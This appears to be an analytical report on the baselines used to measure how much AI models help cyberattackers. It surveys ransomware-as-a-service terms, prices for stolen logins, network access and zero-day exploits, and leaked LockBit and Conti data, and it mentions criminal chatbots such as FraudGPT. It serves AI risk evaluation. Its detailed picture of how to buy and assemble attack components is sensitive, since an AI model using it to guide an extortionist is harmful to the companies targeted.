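# Cybercrime services and existing state tools as baselines for measuring AI uplift

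## What AI assistance is being compared with

AI uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve, or in the harm they are expected to cause, when an AI system becomes available to them. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers estimate it to judge whether releasing a model would make misuse, including cyberattacks, more likely or more damaging. Every estimate compares an attacker who has the AI system with the same attacker without it. The case without it is called the counterfactual baseline. For cyberattacks, this baseline is hard to determine because criminals can buy many parts of an attack from other criminals, and governments with hacking programmes already own or commission their tools.

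Suppose a man with no hacking experience wants to lock a company's files and demand money for their release, and he has a capable AI model whose safeguards do not stop him. How much the model helps depends on what he would do without it. If he would teach himself from forums, manuals and public code, the model helps a lot, because its explanations and working scripts save him study. If he would buy a login to the company's network from one seller and rent ransomware from another, the model helps only by doing some things better or more cheaply than the sellers, or by helping him use what they sold him. If he would use another AI model, only the difference between the two models counts. If he would give up, the whole attack counts as the model's contribution, because it would not happen otherwise.

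When a would-be extortionist gives up, his willingness to attack has changed rather than his ability, and this affects a different part of the risk calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack and breaks expected harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Giving up lowers the number of attackers but doesn't change the chance that an attempt succeeds. An experiment that only scores how well volunteers carry out hacking tasks will therefore miss this effect.

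### Uplift, marginal risk and the baselines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists different ways that researchers and companies use the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute associates the term with bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. OpenAI's usage therefore changes the baseline from a person without AI to an older model.

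The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical uplift study as one in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI system against a baseline "such as merely having internet access". Some researchers report the ratio of the two scores, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes, and others report the difference.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds over the chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophic outcomes are too rare and too dependent on context for a firm estimate of absolute risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase can represent very different amounts of harm. Its example is that a 5% rise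 in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The idea entered the debate about AI largely through the argument over open models, which anyone can download and run. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a six-step framework for showing marginal risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises the steps as identifying the threat, assessing the risk that exists without open models, assessing the defences that exist without them, producing evidence of added risk, judging how easily defenders could meet it, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions. The first three steps come before any measurement of what the model does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied the framework to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal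 risk low at the time. It also warned against applying that result to malware, which needs its own analysis.

Four baselines recur in the literature on cyberattacks. The unaided baseline gives the attacker only personal skill and ordinary public information. The market baseline also lets the attacker buy, rent or reuse existing attack tools and services. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline is one that already contains the other available models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, the source of the last two terms, gives "only having 2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline and includes the most risk-enabling models already available in the post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays at a fixed date while a post-AI baseline moves up with each release, and researchers dispute whether safety decisions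 should rest on a baseline that moves.

### Two separate choices

Evaluators choose separately whether the imagined attacker may make purchases and whether the attacker may use other AI models. Calling a baseline "no-AI" leaves open whether the attacker has money to spend, and an evaluator who compares a new model with its competitors may still be imagining an attacker who works alone. For the novice extortionist, the two choices give four comparisons.

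| | No modern AI (pre-AI) | Other AI models available (post-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| No purchases | The unaided baseline: he learns from public information and does everything himself | He does everything himself, with help from another available model |
| Purchases allowed (market) | He buys a login and rents ransomware in a world without modern AI | He buys a login, rents ransomware and also uses another available model |

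Most controlled trials fall in the top left cell. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the common design, in which a treatment group has AI tools and a control group has basic internet access but no AI. It adds that researchers can design the control group in many ways and may struggle to make it a realistic baseline. This is harder still in a cyberattack study, because real attackers can also buy cybercrime services.

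Murray and colleagues' study belongs in the bottom left cell, partly because of how they estimated their no-AI baseline. They used crime statistics, case studies and expert review, drawing mostly on years in which, in their judgement, attackers had not yet widely adopted AI. Criminals bought services in those years, so records of what they did reflect those purchases even if a modeller doesn't mention them. One of the nine scenarios explicitly includes such a purchase, with an attacker who begins a data theft by buying stolen credentials.

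The comparison in the bottom right cell is the most demanding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks evaluators to compare an open model with both existing tools and proprietary models, arguing that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It says most evaluations still do not make these comparisons systematically.

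The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. In *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece for computing professionals, Alex Williams describes subscriptions to FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots that their sellers market to criminals. A criminal who subscribes is both buying a service and using an AI model, so a survey of what criminals can buy today no longer describes a pre-AI market. The post-AI column is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a company can count only its competitors' models as already available, or include its own earlier models too.

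Moving down the table does not always make the estimate smaller. In a market comparison, the novice can buy ransomware whether or not he has the new model. If he can run it only with the model's instructions, the uplift may be larger than it would be for someone who buys nothing.

### The stages of an attack

An extortion attack has four broad stages. First, the attacker gets into the victim's network, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in internet-facing software. He then explores the network, gains control of more powerful accounts and moves from machine to machine. Next, he steals data, encrypts it so the victim cannot use it, or both. Finally, he contacts the victim, negotiates and collects a ransom, and converts it into money he can spend.

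Security specialists divide the work more finely. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses seven steps, based on the "cyber kill chain" of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Murray and colleagues prefer MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. They note that real attackers skip some tactics, repeat others and change the order. The tactics cover the first three stages in detail, but none is devoted to negotiating with a victim or collecting the money. That gap matters for crime because the tedious work of running the business can hold attackers back. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) lists administration, customer management and "cashing out" among the tasks that criminals must automate before many of their schemes can grow.

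Stages matter to a baseline because one weak stage can make the whole attack fail. In the models of Murray and colleagues, the attacker must succeed at every stage included in the scenario. In an invented example, a novice has a 90% chance of success at each of three stages and a 10% chance of obtaining access. If each figure assumes success at the earlier stages, the novice's overall chance is about 7%. Assistance that makes one of the strong stages certain raises the overall chance to about 8%, while assistance that brings the chance of obtaining access up to 90% raises it to about 66%. Estimating how much a model adds therefore requires knowing which stage is holding the attacker back and whether somebody already sells a remedy for it.

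### From home-made tools to services

Hughes and colleagues describe a small population of fairly skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s who built their own tools, met on bulletin boards and broke into corporate and government networks. Larger communities formed as people came onto the web in the 1990s, and beginners, whom the veterans called "skids", started out by running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. A market for such tools followed. Many were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with configuring and operating them, and producers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialised suppliers sell or rent out separate parts of an attack. Suppliers have specialised further since the 2000s. Initial access brokers gain access to organisations' networks and sell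 it to others, while other groups rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS), as Alex Williams describes it, an operator maintains the malicious software, the site for publishing stolen data and the payment system, while attackers known as affiliates break in and negotiate.

Cybercrime suppliers mostly repackage existing techniques. According to Hughes and colleagues, new classes of vulnerability and new high-end techniques rarely originate in the criminal underground, which lacks the research money and skills. They come from universities, security companies and government agencies, and criminals adapt them later. A baseline built from what an ordinary criminal can buy therefore consists largely of mature, tested tools and services, and it can leave out techniques that a government already has.

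### Who the attacker is

A baseline also has to specify the attacker, because an AI model that greatly helps a hobbyist may not help an intelligence agency at all. Many analysts use a five-level scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions. The figures describe the resources behind a single operation, and each level includes the capacities of the levels below it.

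| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Example actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
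| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions, a year | Up to $10 million | A leading state-sponsored hacking group |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

The levels mark thresholds along a continuum, and they classify operations rather than people. A capable criminal group may run a careless, untargeted campaign that counts only as OC2. OC3 is the most mixed level because it also includes operations by disgruntled employees, who have far fewer resources than a criminal group but start with access to the organisation. Murray and colleagues adapt the scale to people by calling someone an OC3 actor if the most advanced operations that person would perform are OC3.

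A novice extortionist belongs at OC1, while Murray and colleagues put ransomware attacks on companies at OC3. Ransomware services offer to make up roughly that difference. An affiliate rents software, a leak site and a payment system that other people built, so his skill and budget alone will not predict what he can do.

The scale's definitions include existing infrastructure too. An OC1 operation starts with none. OC2 assumes personal infrastructure, OC3 major attack infrastructure, and OC5 state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades. An unaided baseline can describe a beginner, but from OC3 upwards it leaves out resources the attacker has by definition. It also distorts costs. RAND notes that a state that has already paid for its tools can run another attack for much less than it would cost to develop and carry out one from scratch.

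## Buying network access and ransomware services

In an opinion piece on criminal markets, Williams writes that ransomware affiliates "can onboard in minutes" and that starting a cybercrime business often costs less than $500. Court cases, payment data and records leaked from ransomware groups confirm that several parts of an attack are cheap, but they also show that the affiliate does much of the break-in himself and that many people who pay to become affiliates never collect a ransom. These limits matter for measuring AI uplift, because a novice who could buy a working extortion attack for $500 would have little need of an AI model.

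In a hypothetical attack, malware copies the saved passwords from the home computer of a manufacturer's employee. An initial access broker buys the passwords, finds one that opens the manufacturer's network, and sells that access to an affiliate. The affiliate explores the network, copies its files, encrypts the originals with ransomware rented from an operator, and negotiates a price with the company. If the company pays, the affiliate and the operator split the payment, and each has to convert their share into cash. Real attacks often skip a supplier, since affiliates can gain access themselves and some ransomware groups have their own brokers.

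### Stolen credentials

Criminals collect logins in bulk with infostealers, programs that copy passwords and other account data from an infected computer. Infostealers also take session cookies, which keep a browser logged in and can let a thief into an account without the password. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint counted 11.1 million infected machines in 2025 and 3.3 billion stolen credentials, cookies and other records, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*.

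Individual logins cost very little. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) started from victims' data that criminals had shared on hacking forums and found access to the same victims for sale on Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace. The median price there was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. The median on a second site, Database Market, was $7. Genesis also gave buyers a special browser for opening the victims' accounts, so the seller had already done some of the technical work.

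A $5 login opens one person's accounts, which may not include any at their employer. The buyer has to search the records for company logins, check that each one still works and get past any second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Police have disrupted the supply of logins but haven't ended it. In May 2025, authorities seized 2,500 domains used by Lumma, a leading infostealer, and that November they took down another, Rhadamanthys. Help Net Security reports that by January 2026 criminals were using Vidar 2.0 more than any other infostealer.

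### Access brokers

An initial access broker sells a way into one organisation's network. ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) describes listings that give the victim's location, estimated revenue and security software, and the privileges of the account for sale. ZeroFox, which sells monitoring of criminal forums, says brokers take over reconnaissance and intrusion work that usually lasts weeks.

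How much work remains for a buyer depends heavily on the type of account they bought. A domain user account is an ordinary employee's account on a company's Windows network. A domain administrator account gives control over accounts and computers across that network, so a buyer who has one can skip taking over more powerful accounts.

The case of Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old broker from St Petersburg, shows how brokers and their buyers can divide the work and the money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkov found vulnerabilities in companies' systems and sold access to other criminals, who infected the networks with malware, encrypted the data and demanded ransoms. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he charged up to $1,000 for access, plus a percentage of the profits. Two of his confirmed victims paid a total of about $1.5 million,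 and his cut was more than $256,000, or about 17%. His access fees for those two networks would have been $2,000 at most, a small fraction of what his buyers paid him.

### Prices and volumes

The most recent figures come from ZeroFox. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that basic access averaged about $1,427 in early 2023 and sold for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Domain administrator credentials averaged about $8,000. ZeroFox's earlier brief, from May 2026, put typical domain user credentials at $500 to $5,000 and access to large enterprises or critical sectors at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. The victim's annual revenue affects the price most, because it determines how large a ransom the buyer can hope for.

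*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports a similar decline. It cites Darkweb IQ, another monitoring firm, which put the average price at $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 and $439 in the first quarter of 2026. ZeroFox gives exactly the same starting price, so the two firms may be using the same data, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives an average of about $671 for 2025, also from Chainalysis's work.

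For *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), the security company Rapid7 collected 530 threads selling network access on five forums in the second half of 2025 and calculated an average asking price of $113,275. A year earlier, its average from three forums was $2,726.

| Source | What it measured | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Darkweb IQ, quoted by Chainalysis | Average price of access, first quarter of 2026 | $439 |
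| ZeroFox, reported by Help Net Security | Basic access, third quarter of 2026 | Under $500 |
| SANS Institute | Average offer, 2025 | About $671 |
| Rapid7 | Average asking price on one forum, RAMP, second half of 2025 | Almost $6,400 |
| ZeroFox | Average for domain administrator credentials | About $8,167 |
| Rapid7 | Average asking price across five forums, second half of 2025 | $113,275 |

Most of the gap comes from differences in method. Rapid7 added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest asking prices. A few extreme offers can pull up an average. RAMP's figure is also less reliable because two users posted 78.8% of the threads that Rapid7 analysed there. The price distribution in the company's previous study, the *2025 Access Brokers Report* (2025), is more useful as a baseline. Nearly 40% of the listings in that study cost between $500 and $1,000.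 A novice should therefore expect to pay hundreds of dollars for ordinary access and thousands for administrator control.

Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in basic prices partly to automation and a surge in infostealer data, which left the market with an oversupply of "cheap but operationally constrained inventory". Some of the fall therefore reflects lower-quality goods rather than lower prices for the same goods.

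Public listings for network access have become less common. ZeroFox counted about 620 in the first quarter of 2025, then 449, 425 and 458 in the following quarters, and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026. ZeroFox considers it very likely that brokers moved their sales into private channels rather than selling less. It cites a rise in the share of listings that mention encrypted or private messaging, from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025.

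Darkweb IQ's counts of privately offered access, which Chainalysis reproduces, only partly fit this explanation. They total nearly 8,900 offers in 2025, compared with fewer than 2,000 public listings in ZeroFox's data, so the private market appears to be much larger. But monthly offers peaked at 1,127 in June 2025, fell to 460 in November, and were 675 in January 2026, only 4% higher than a year earlier. If brokers had simply moved their public sales to private channels, private offers should have kept rising, although monitoring firms are least likely to see the most private deals.

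### Costs and risks beyond the listed price

A buyer may first have to gain entry to the market. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) studied 23 underground communities after two years of infiltration. The researchers needed an invitation to join one forum and paid registration fees at two others. Another forum tested their knowledge of penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses) and asked why they wanted to join. Generic answers about commercial opportunities were enough to explain their interest, so the barrier is not especially high for someone who knows the field, though a complete beginner might fail the technical questions.

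Forums that are easy to join offer less protection against fraud. Rapid7 describes RAMP as a high-trust, invitation-only forum and DarkForums as having relatively open registration. ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group, attacked DarkForums and accused its owner of fraud. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) attributes the attack to probable retaliation for the owner scamming members and selling false data under invented usernames. A newcomer without contacts is likely to end up on a forum like DarkForums, and he can't sue a seller who cheats him.

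Access can also stop working before it is used, because an employee changes a password or the company notices the intrusion and closes the account. ZeroFox says listings often appear days or weeks before anyone buys, and that buyers pay more for access the victim is unlikely to discover. If, hypothetically, one in three $450 purchases still worked when the buyer tried it, each usable entry would cost him $1,350 on average, not counting the time lost on the other two.

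Police have also made the market less dependable. Help Net Security reports that the market lost three forums within nine months: XSS and RAMP to seizures, in July 2025 and the following January, and then LeakBase in March. A seizure can erase sellers' listings and reputations, and it may give investigators a record of who bought what. Criminals expose each other too. ShinyHunters' post about DarkForums listed about 97,400 entries with hostnames from home internet providers.

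### The ransomware operator's terms

Once an affiliate has access, the operator supplies most of the remaining software and infrastructure. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 168,000 leaked messages of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of its time, and notes that the ransomware comes with an administration panel through which affiliates negotiate. Flashpoint attributed more than 87% of the ransomware attacks it recorded in 2025 to groups that offer ransomware services.

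Affiliates pay a fee, a share of the ransom, or both. Williams gives the typical split as 70% to the affiliate and 30% to the operator, but payment records suggest a smaller cut for the operator. Gray and colleagues looked for Bitcoin payments that the recipients had immediately split by an exact percentage, and found 17 among 32 confirmed Conti ransom addresses. The operator's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. For Ryuk, widely believed to be Conti's predecessor, it was most often 35%.

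A later leak gives similar numbers for LockBit, which other criminals rented for years. In May 2025 someone broke into its management panel and published the database. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced 19 Bitcoin addresses that affiliates had given to victims in negotiation chats and that had received money. In 16 cases, 19% to 20% of a transfer went to an address belonging to LockBit's administrators, which matched LockBit's advertised terms.

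The affiliate's large share of the ransom is some evidence of how much he contributes. Operators compete for affiliates, and they would not need to give up four-fifths of the money if anyone could do the rest of the job. The share is an imperfect measure because it also pays affiliates for the risk of arrest, and because an operator can let another affiliate use existing software at little extra cost.

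Entry requirements vary between groups and over time. Early LockBit affiliates paid thousands of dollars to join. By the time of the 2025 leak, the group also ran a low-tier programme with a $777 registration fee, which Castaño and colleagues describe as a side project for scouting recruits. LockBit had created 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for these invitations, but only 12 had received money. Some recruits may have paid in Monero, which is harder to trace, so the number who paid could be higher. Williams' claim about joining in minutes is still plausible for this programme, if joining means receiving an account.

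### The affiliate's work inside the network

A ransomware affiliate who has an account with an operator must still work through the victim's network. In the LockBit attacks that Castaño and colleagues describe, the intruder has to explore the network, spread through it, and steal and encrypt data. He also disables security software and installs tools that let him return.

The rented software does part of the work of an attack. LockBit 3.0 can copy itself to other machines and interfere with the victim's defences, and attackers often use StealBit with it to steal data. But the intruder also relies on separate programs, such as Cobalt Strike, which security testers use to control machines they have broken into. Someone has to choose among these tools, notice when the victim's security software blocks one, and find another way through an unfamiliar network.

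Paying more for access removes some of the work. Among the listings in Rapid7's sample that stated the account's privileges, 32.1% offered domain administrator access. ZeroFox says that affiliates can go from obtaining credentials to deploying ransomware within hours, which is more plausible if they have administrator control. An experienced affiliate may manage it, but ZeroFox does not say how many buyers do. Domain administrator access would cost about $8,000, which is eight times the whole budget of an OC1 operation (the amateur level on the five-level scale) and most of the $10,000 available at OC2. The buyer would still have to get past security software, deal with backups and decide which data to steal.

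Conti's recruitment shows that skilled intruders were hard to find. Its representative on RAMP advertised for Russian-speaking penetration testers, asking for "top networkers" who could get around difficult antivirus products. Conti also trained its affiliates, and in August 2021 one of them, apparently angry with the group, leaked its internal training materials. Affiliates could therefore get written instruction before capable AI models existed. Before crediting a model with explaining the stages of an attack, an evaluator should ask whether the user would otherwise have had a manual from the ransomware operator.

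The best evidence on how affiliates fare comes from Operation Cronos, an international police action against LockBit. The UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* gives figures for 194 affiliates who used the service up to February 2024.

| Stage reached | Affiliates |
|---|---|
| Joined the service | 194 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 |
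| Appear to have received a ransom | 80 |

The last figure is the 119 negotiators minus the 39 who seem never to have received a payment. Up to 114 affiliates, or 59%, therefore paid to join and earned nothing. They had the same ransomware, leak site and payment system as the successful affiliates. Lack of skill probably explains many of the failures, although the figures don't separate it from other causes. Some members may have joined shortly before the police action, lost interest, attacked companies that refused to pay, or been researchers or informants.

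The pattern is similar in the 2025 leak, though the numbers are smaller. Of 75 accounts in the panel, LockBit had labelled 62 "newbie", five "verified", four "pentester" and one "scammer". The 19 addresses from the negotiation chats received about 6.8 bitcoin, or roughly $700,000 at the exchange rate that Castaño and colleagues use elsewhere. That total is modest for a famous group, but it is probably an underestimate. Three other LockBit addresses received about 4.3 bitcoin that the researchers could not link to any chat. If this was also a 20% share, it came from about another 21 bitcoin in ransoms.

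### Negotiating and getting paid

The affiliate usually handles the negotiation, with help from the operator's panel and the group's shared habits. Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages in 51 LockBit chats by meaning and charted which kinds tended to follow one another. The same sequences recurred across the chats, and they included demands, a free test decryption, threats to publish data and bargaining over price. The researchers conclude that LockBit had a de facto playbook that it could pass on to affiliates. The messages alone can't prove that a written script existed, since negotiators facing the same situation may settle on similar wording.

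Working out how much a victim can afford is the harder part of the job. In several chats the affiliate cited the victim's insurance contract, and in another he cited its bank statements. Someone had read through the stolen files to find these documents. Affiliates also had to deal with victims who had paid and still could not recover their files. When a victim turned out to be Russian, the affiliate passed the problem to LockBit's administrator, who proposed a free decryption tool.

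Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid 28% of ransoms in 2025, possibly the lowest share on record. It traced about $820 million in payments, down 8% from $892 million in 2024, while the number of victims that groups claimed on their websites rose by 50%. Payment totals tend to grow as investigators identify more addresses, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. The counts of claimed victims are even less reliable, because some groups repost old victims or copy names from competitors.

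Other sources measure ransom payments differently. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counts payments that financial institutions report to it. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) gives the network's total as $1.1 billion for 2023 and less for 2024. TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that Rapid7 estimates $529.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than two and a half times Chainalysis's quarterly average for 2025. Rapid7 bases its estimate on its own research telemetry, while Chainalysis traces payments on public blockchains, so Chainalysis's total is safer to use, as a minimum.

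Sources disagree even on whether the typical ransom payment is rising or falling. Chainalysis found that the median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack, found that the median fell. The survey covers different victims and a slightly different period, and a change in which victims pay can move a median sharply.

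If an affiliate received the median ransom payment reported by Chainalysis and gave the operator 20%, he would keep about $47,600. Access bought for $439 would cost less than 1% of the ransom. Across the whole market, Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025 and nearly 58 times as much in ransom payments, which it calls a substantial return on investment. An individual buyer should not expect that return, because many attacks don't start with a broker, brokers also sell to each other, and the calculation leaves out the affiliate's labour and every attack that earned nothing.

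Criminals then have to launder the money, and they can use services that have many other customers. Gray and colleagues traced likely Conti and Ryuk ransoms to cryptocurrency exchanges and related services, including $17.9 million to Huobi, $14.4 million to Ren and $12.6 million to Binance. In the LockBit data, about 26% of the ransom money went to exchanges almost immediately. Much of the rest passed through two exchange addresses that had each handled more than 200,000 bitcoin. Those totals reflect the exchanges' general business, so they show how easily ransoms can mix with other money but not how much LockBit laundered. Each party still has to withdraw its share anonymously, and large exchanges ask customers for identification.

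### Which parts have become standard products

In economics, a good becomes a commodity when buyers can get much the same thing from many sellers and choose mainly on price. Cheap logins fit this description well, and basic network access fairly well. Ransomware is also widely available, but the buyer enters a continuing relationship with the operator, who can inspect the buyer's work and expel him. Some cybercrime has gone further. Hughes and colleagues describe schemes in which a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill run the tools.

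Extortion of companies has not reached that point, because every network is different and the intruder has to respond to what he finds. One Conti manager reported 81 people on his teams, including programmers, reverse engineers and a group that researched targets, with salaries that totalled $146,294 a month. Gray and colleagues identified $31.2 million in Conti's expenses over the period they studied, most of it salaries. Some of these employees made the product that affiliates rented. But Conti would have had less reason to recruit, train and manage so many people if it could have bought all the labour it needed job by job.

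The most valuable access is also becoming harder for strangers to buy. According to Help Net Security, ZeroFox's researchers expect cheap access to keep being sold in bulk, while expensive access is sold through private relationships. An established affiliate may be able to buy administrator control from a broker he trusts, while a novice with the same $8,000 finds only public offers of uncertain quality. A market baseline therefore has to specify the attacker's contacts as well as his budget.

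## Buying or reusing software exploits

Besides using a stolen login, attackers can get into a company's network with an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of a software vulnerability. Exploits range in price from free to millions of dollars. An evaluator who claims that an AI model saves attackers the price of an exploit therefore has to say which exploit the model replaces and whether those attackers could have bought it.

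An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that some users have not yet patched. Anyone can download free exploit code for many n-days. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Brokers buy zero-days from the researchers who find them, then resell them to governments and government contractors. Criminals also sell or rent exploits to one another on forums.

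### Free code for known flaws

An ordinary attacker's baseline is mostly free n-day exploit code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies haven't patched. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat discussions from the criminal underground and found that cybercriminals' coding already relied heavily on old, ready-made scripts and exploits.

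Free exploit code isn't guaranteed to work. Some of it is only a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, usually by crashing the program, but doesn't give the attacker control. Even a complete exploit may fail. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model built one that worked almost every time. Buyers pay for that reliability because an attacker may get only one attempt.

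A free exploit stays useful until the target installs the patch. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11 (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Many businesses take weeks or months to install a patch. Industrial controllers and medical devices can stay vulnerable even longer, because their owners have to wait for a fixed maintenance period or for the manufacturer.

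Free exploit code can also take weeks to appear. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw disclosed in 2023, took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. State hackers use n-days too. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* describes a group that began exploiting a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access equipment about a month after the patch, and Google links the same group to China.

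### Exploits in criminal markets

The best evidence on criminal exploit sales is old. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses data on trade from 2010 to 2017, collected by infiltrating a prominent Russian forum. Members traded exploits for infecting large numbers of users, rather than zero-days or attacks on chosen victims. The number of traders and exploits grew over the period, and prices rose. Some sellers rented out exploits as a service instead of selling them, which appeared to cut costs drastically.

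Allodi then compared the forum's records with data from the security company Symantec on exploits detected in large-scale attacks. Exploits that members discussed more were more likely to appear in real attacks, and expensive exploits were less likely to be used at scale. If price was the obstacle, a model that makes exploits cheaply could increase mass attacks. But the correlation with price could also arise because sellers can charge more when they promise to sell to only a few customers, and an exploit with few users will appear in fewer attacks whatever it costs.

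The prices criminals have recently paid for exploits are hard to verify. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of about 150 prices, gives the example of a $30,000 listing for an exploit against Fortinet's firewall software. It ranks forum listings second from the bottom on its eight-step scale of evidence, because an asking price doesn't show that anyone paid.

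The richest criminal groups also use zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-day attacks in 2025, attributes nine exploited zero-days to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Attackers reportedly used two of the nine in operations that led to ransomware. These counts don't show whether the groups bought the exploits, developed them or got them from allies. Buying is plausible because, according to CPO Magazine, the US National Security Agency had already warned that some of the biggest Russia-based ransomware groups could afford zero-days.

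### Zero-days sold through brokers

Brokers publish the prices they offer researchers for exploits. The table compares offers from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers report the winning flaws to the software's maker. TrendAI, whose bug bounty programme runs the contest, collected both sets of figures. A full chain is a set of exploits that together take over a device.

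| Target | Crowdfense's offer for a secret exploit | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain that needs no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | $150,000 to $250,000 (any phone) |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 (any major browser) |
| Windows, from an ordinary account to full control | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 | Not in the contest |
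| D-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

The difference between the columns is largely what buyers pay for secrecy. Crowdfense's clients want a flaw that nobody will patch, while the contest's winners give up secrecy and receive public credit. This premium is very large for phones and small for Windows. TrendAI considers exploits for firewalls and routers underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to states that want to spend little.

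Crowdfense's 2024 price list is still the fullest recent one. Security Affairs reported that its programme offered $10,000 to $9 million for exclusive, previously unreported exploits, with partial chains priced in proportion. Brokers' offers for the same target can differ widely. Red Hot Cyber compares Crowdfense's maximum of $4 million for Telegram with $2 million from a newer buyer, Advanced Security Solutions. Older lists are useful mainly as history. Netragard (2010), a US broker, started its bids at about $15,000.

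Brokers' advertised prices are offers rather than completed sales, and the largest offers get the most publicity. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, announced in 2023 that it would pay up to $20 million for phone exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites a US criminal case in which the same broker paid $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each, for eight exploits that a manager had stolen from a defence contractor. This case doesn't prove that the $20 million offer was false, because thieves usually sell at a discount and the eight were probably not all chains of phone exploits.

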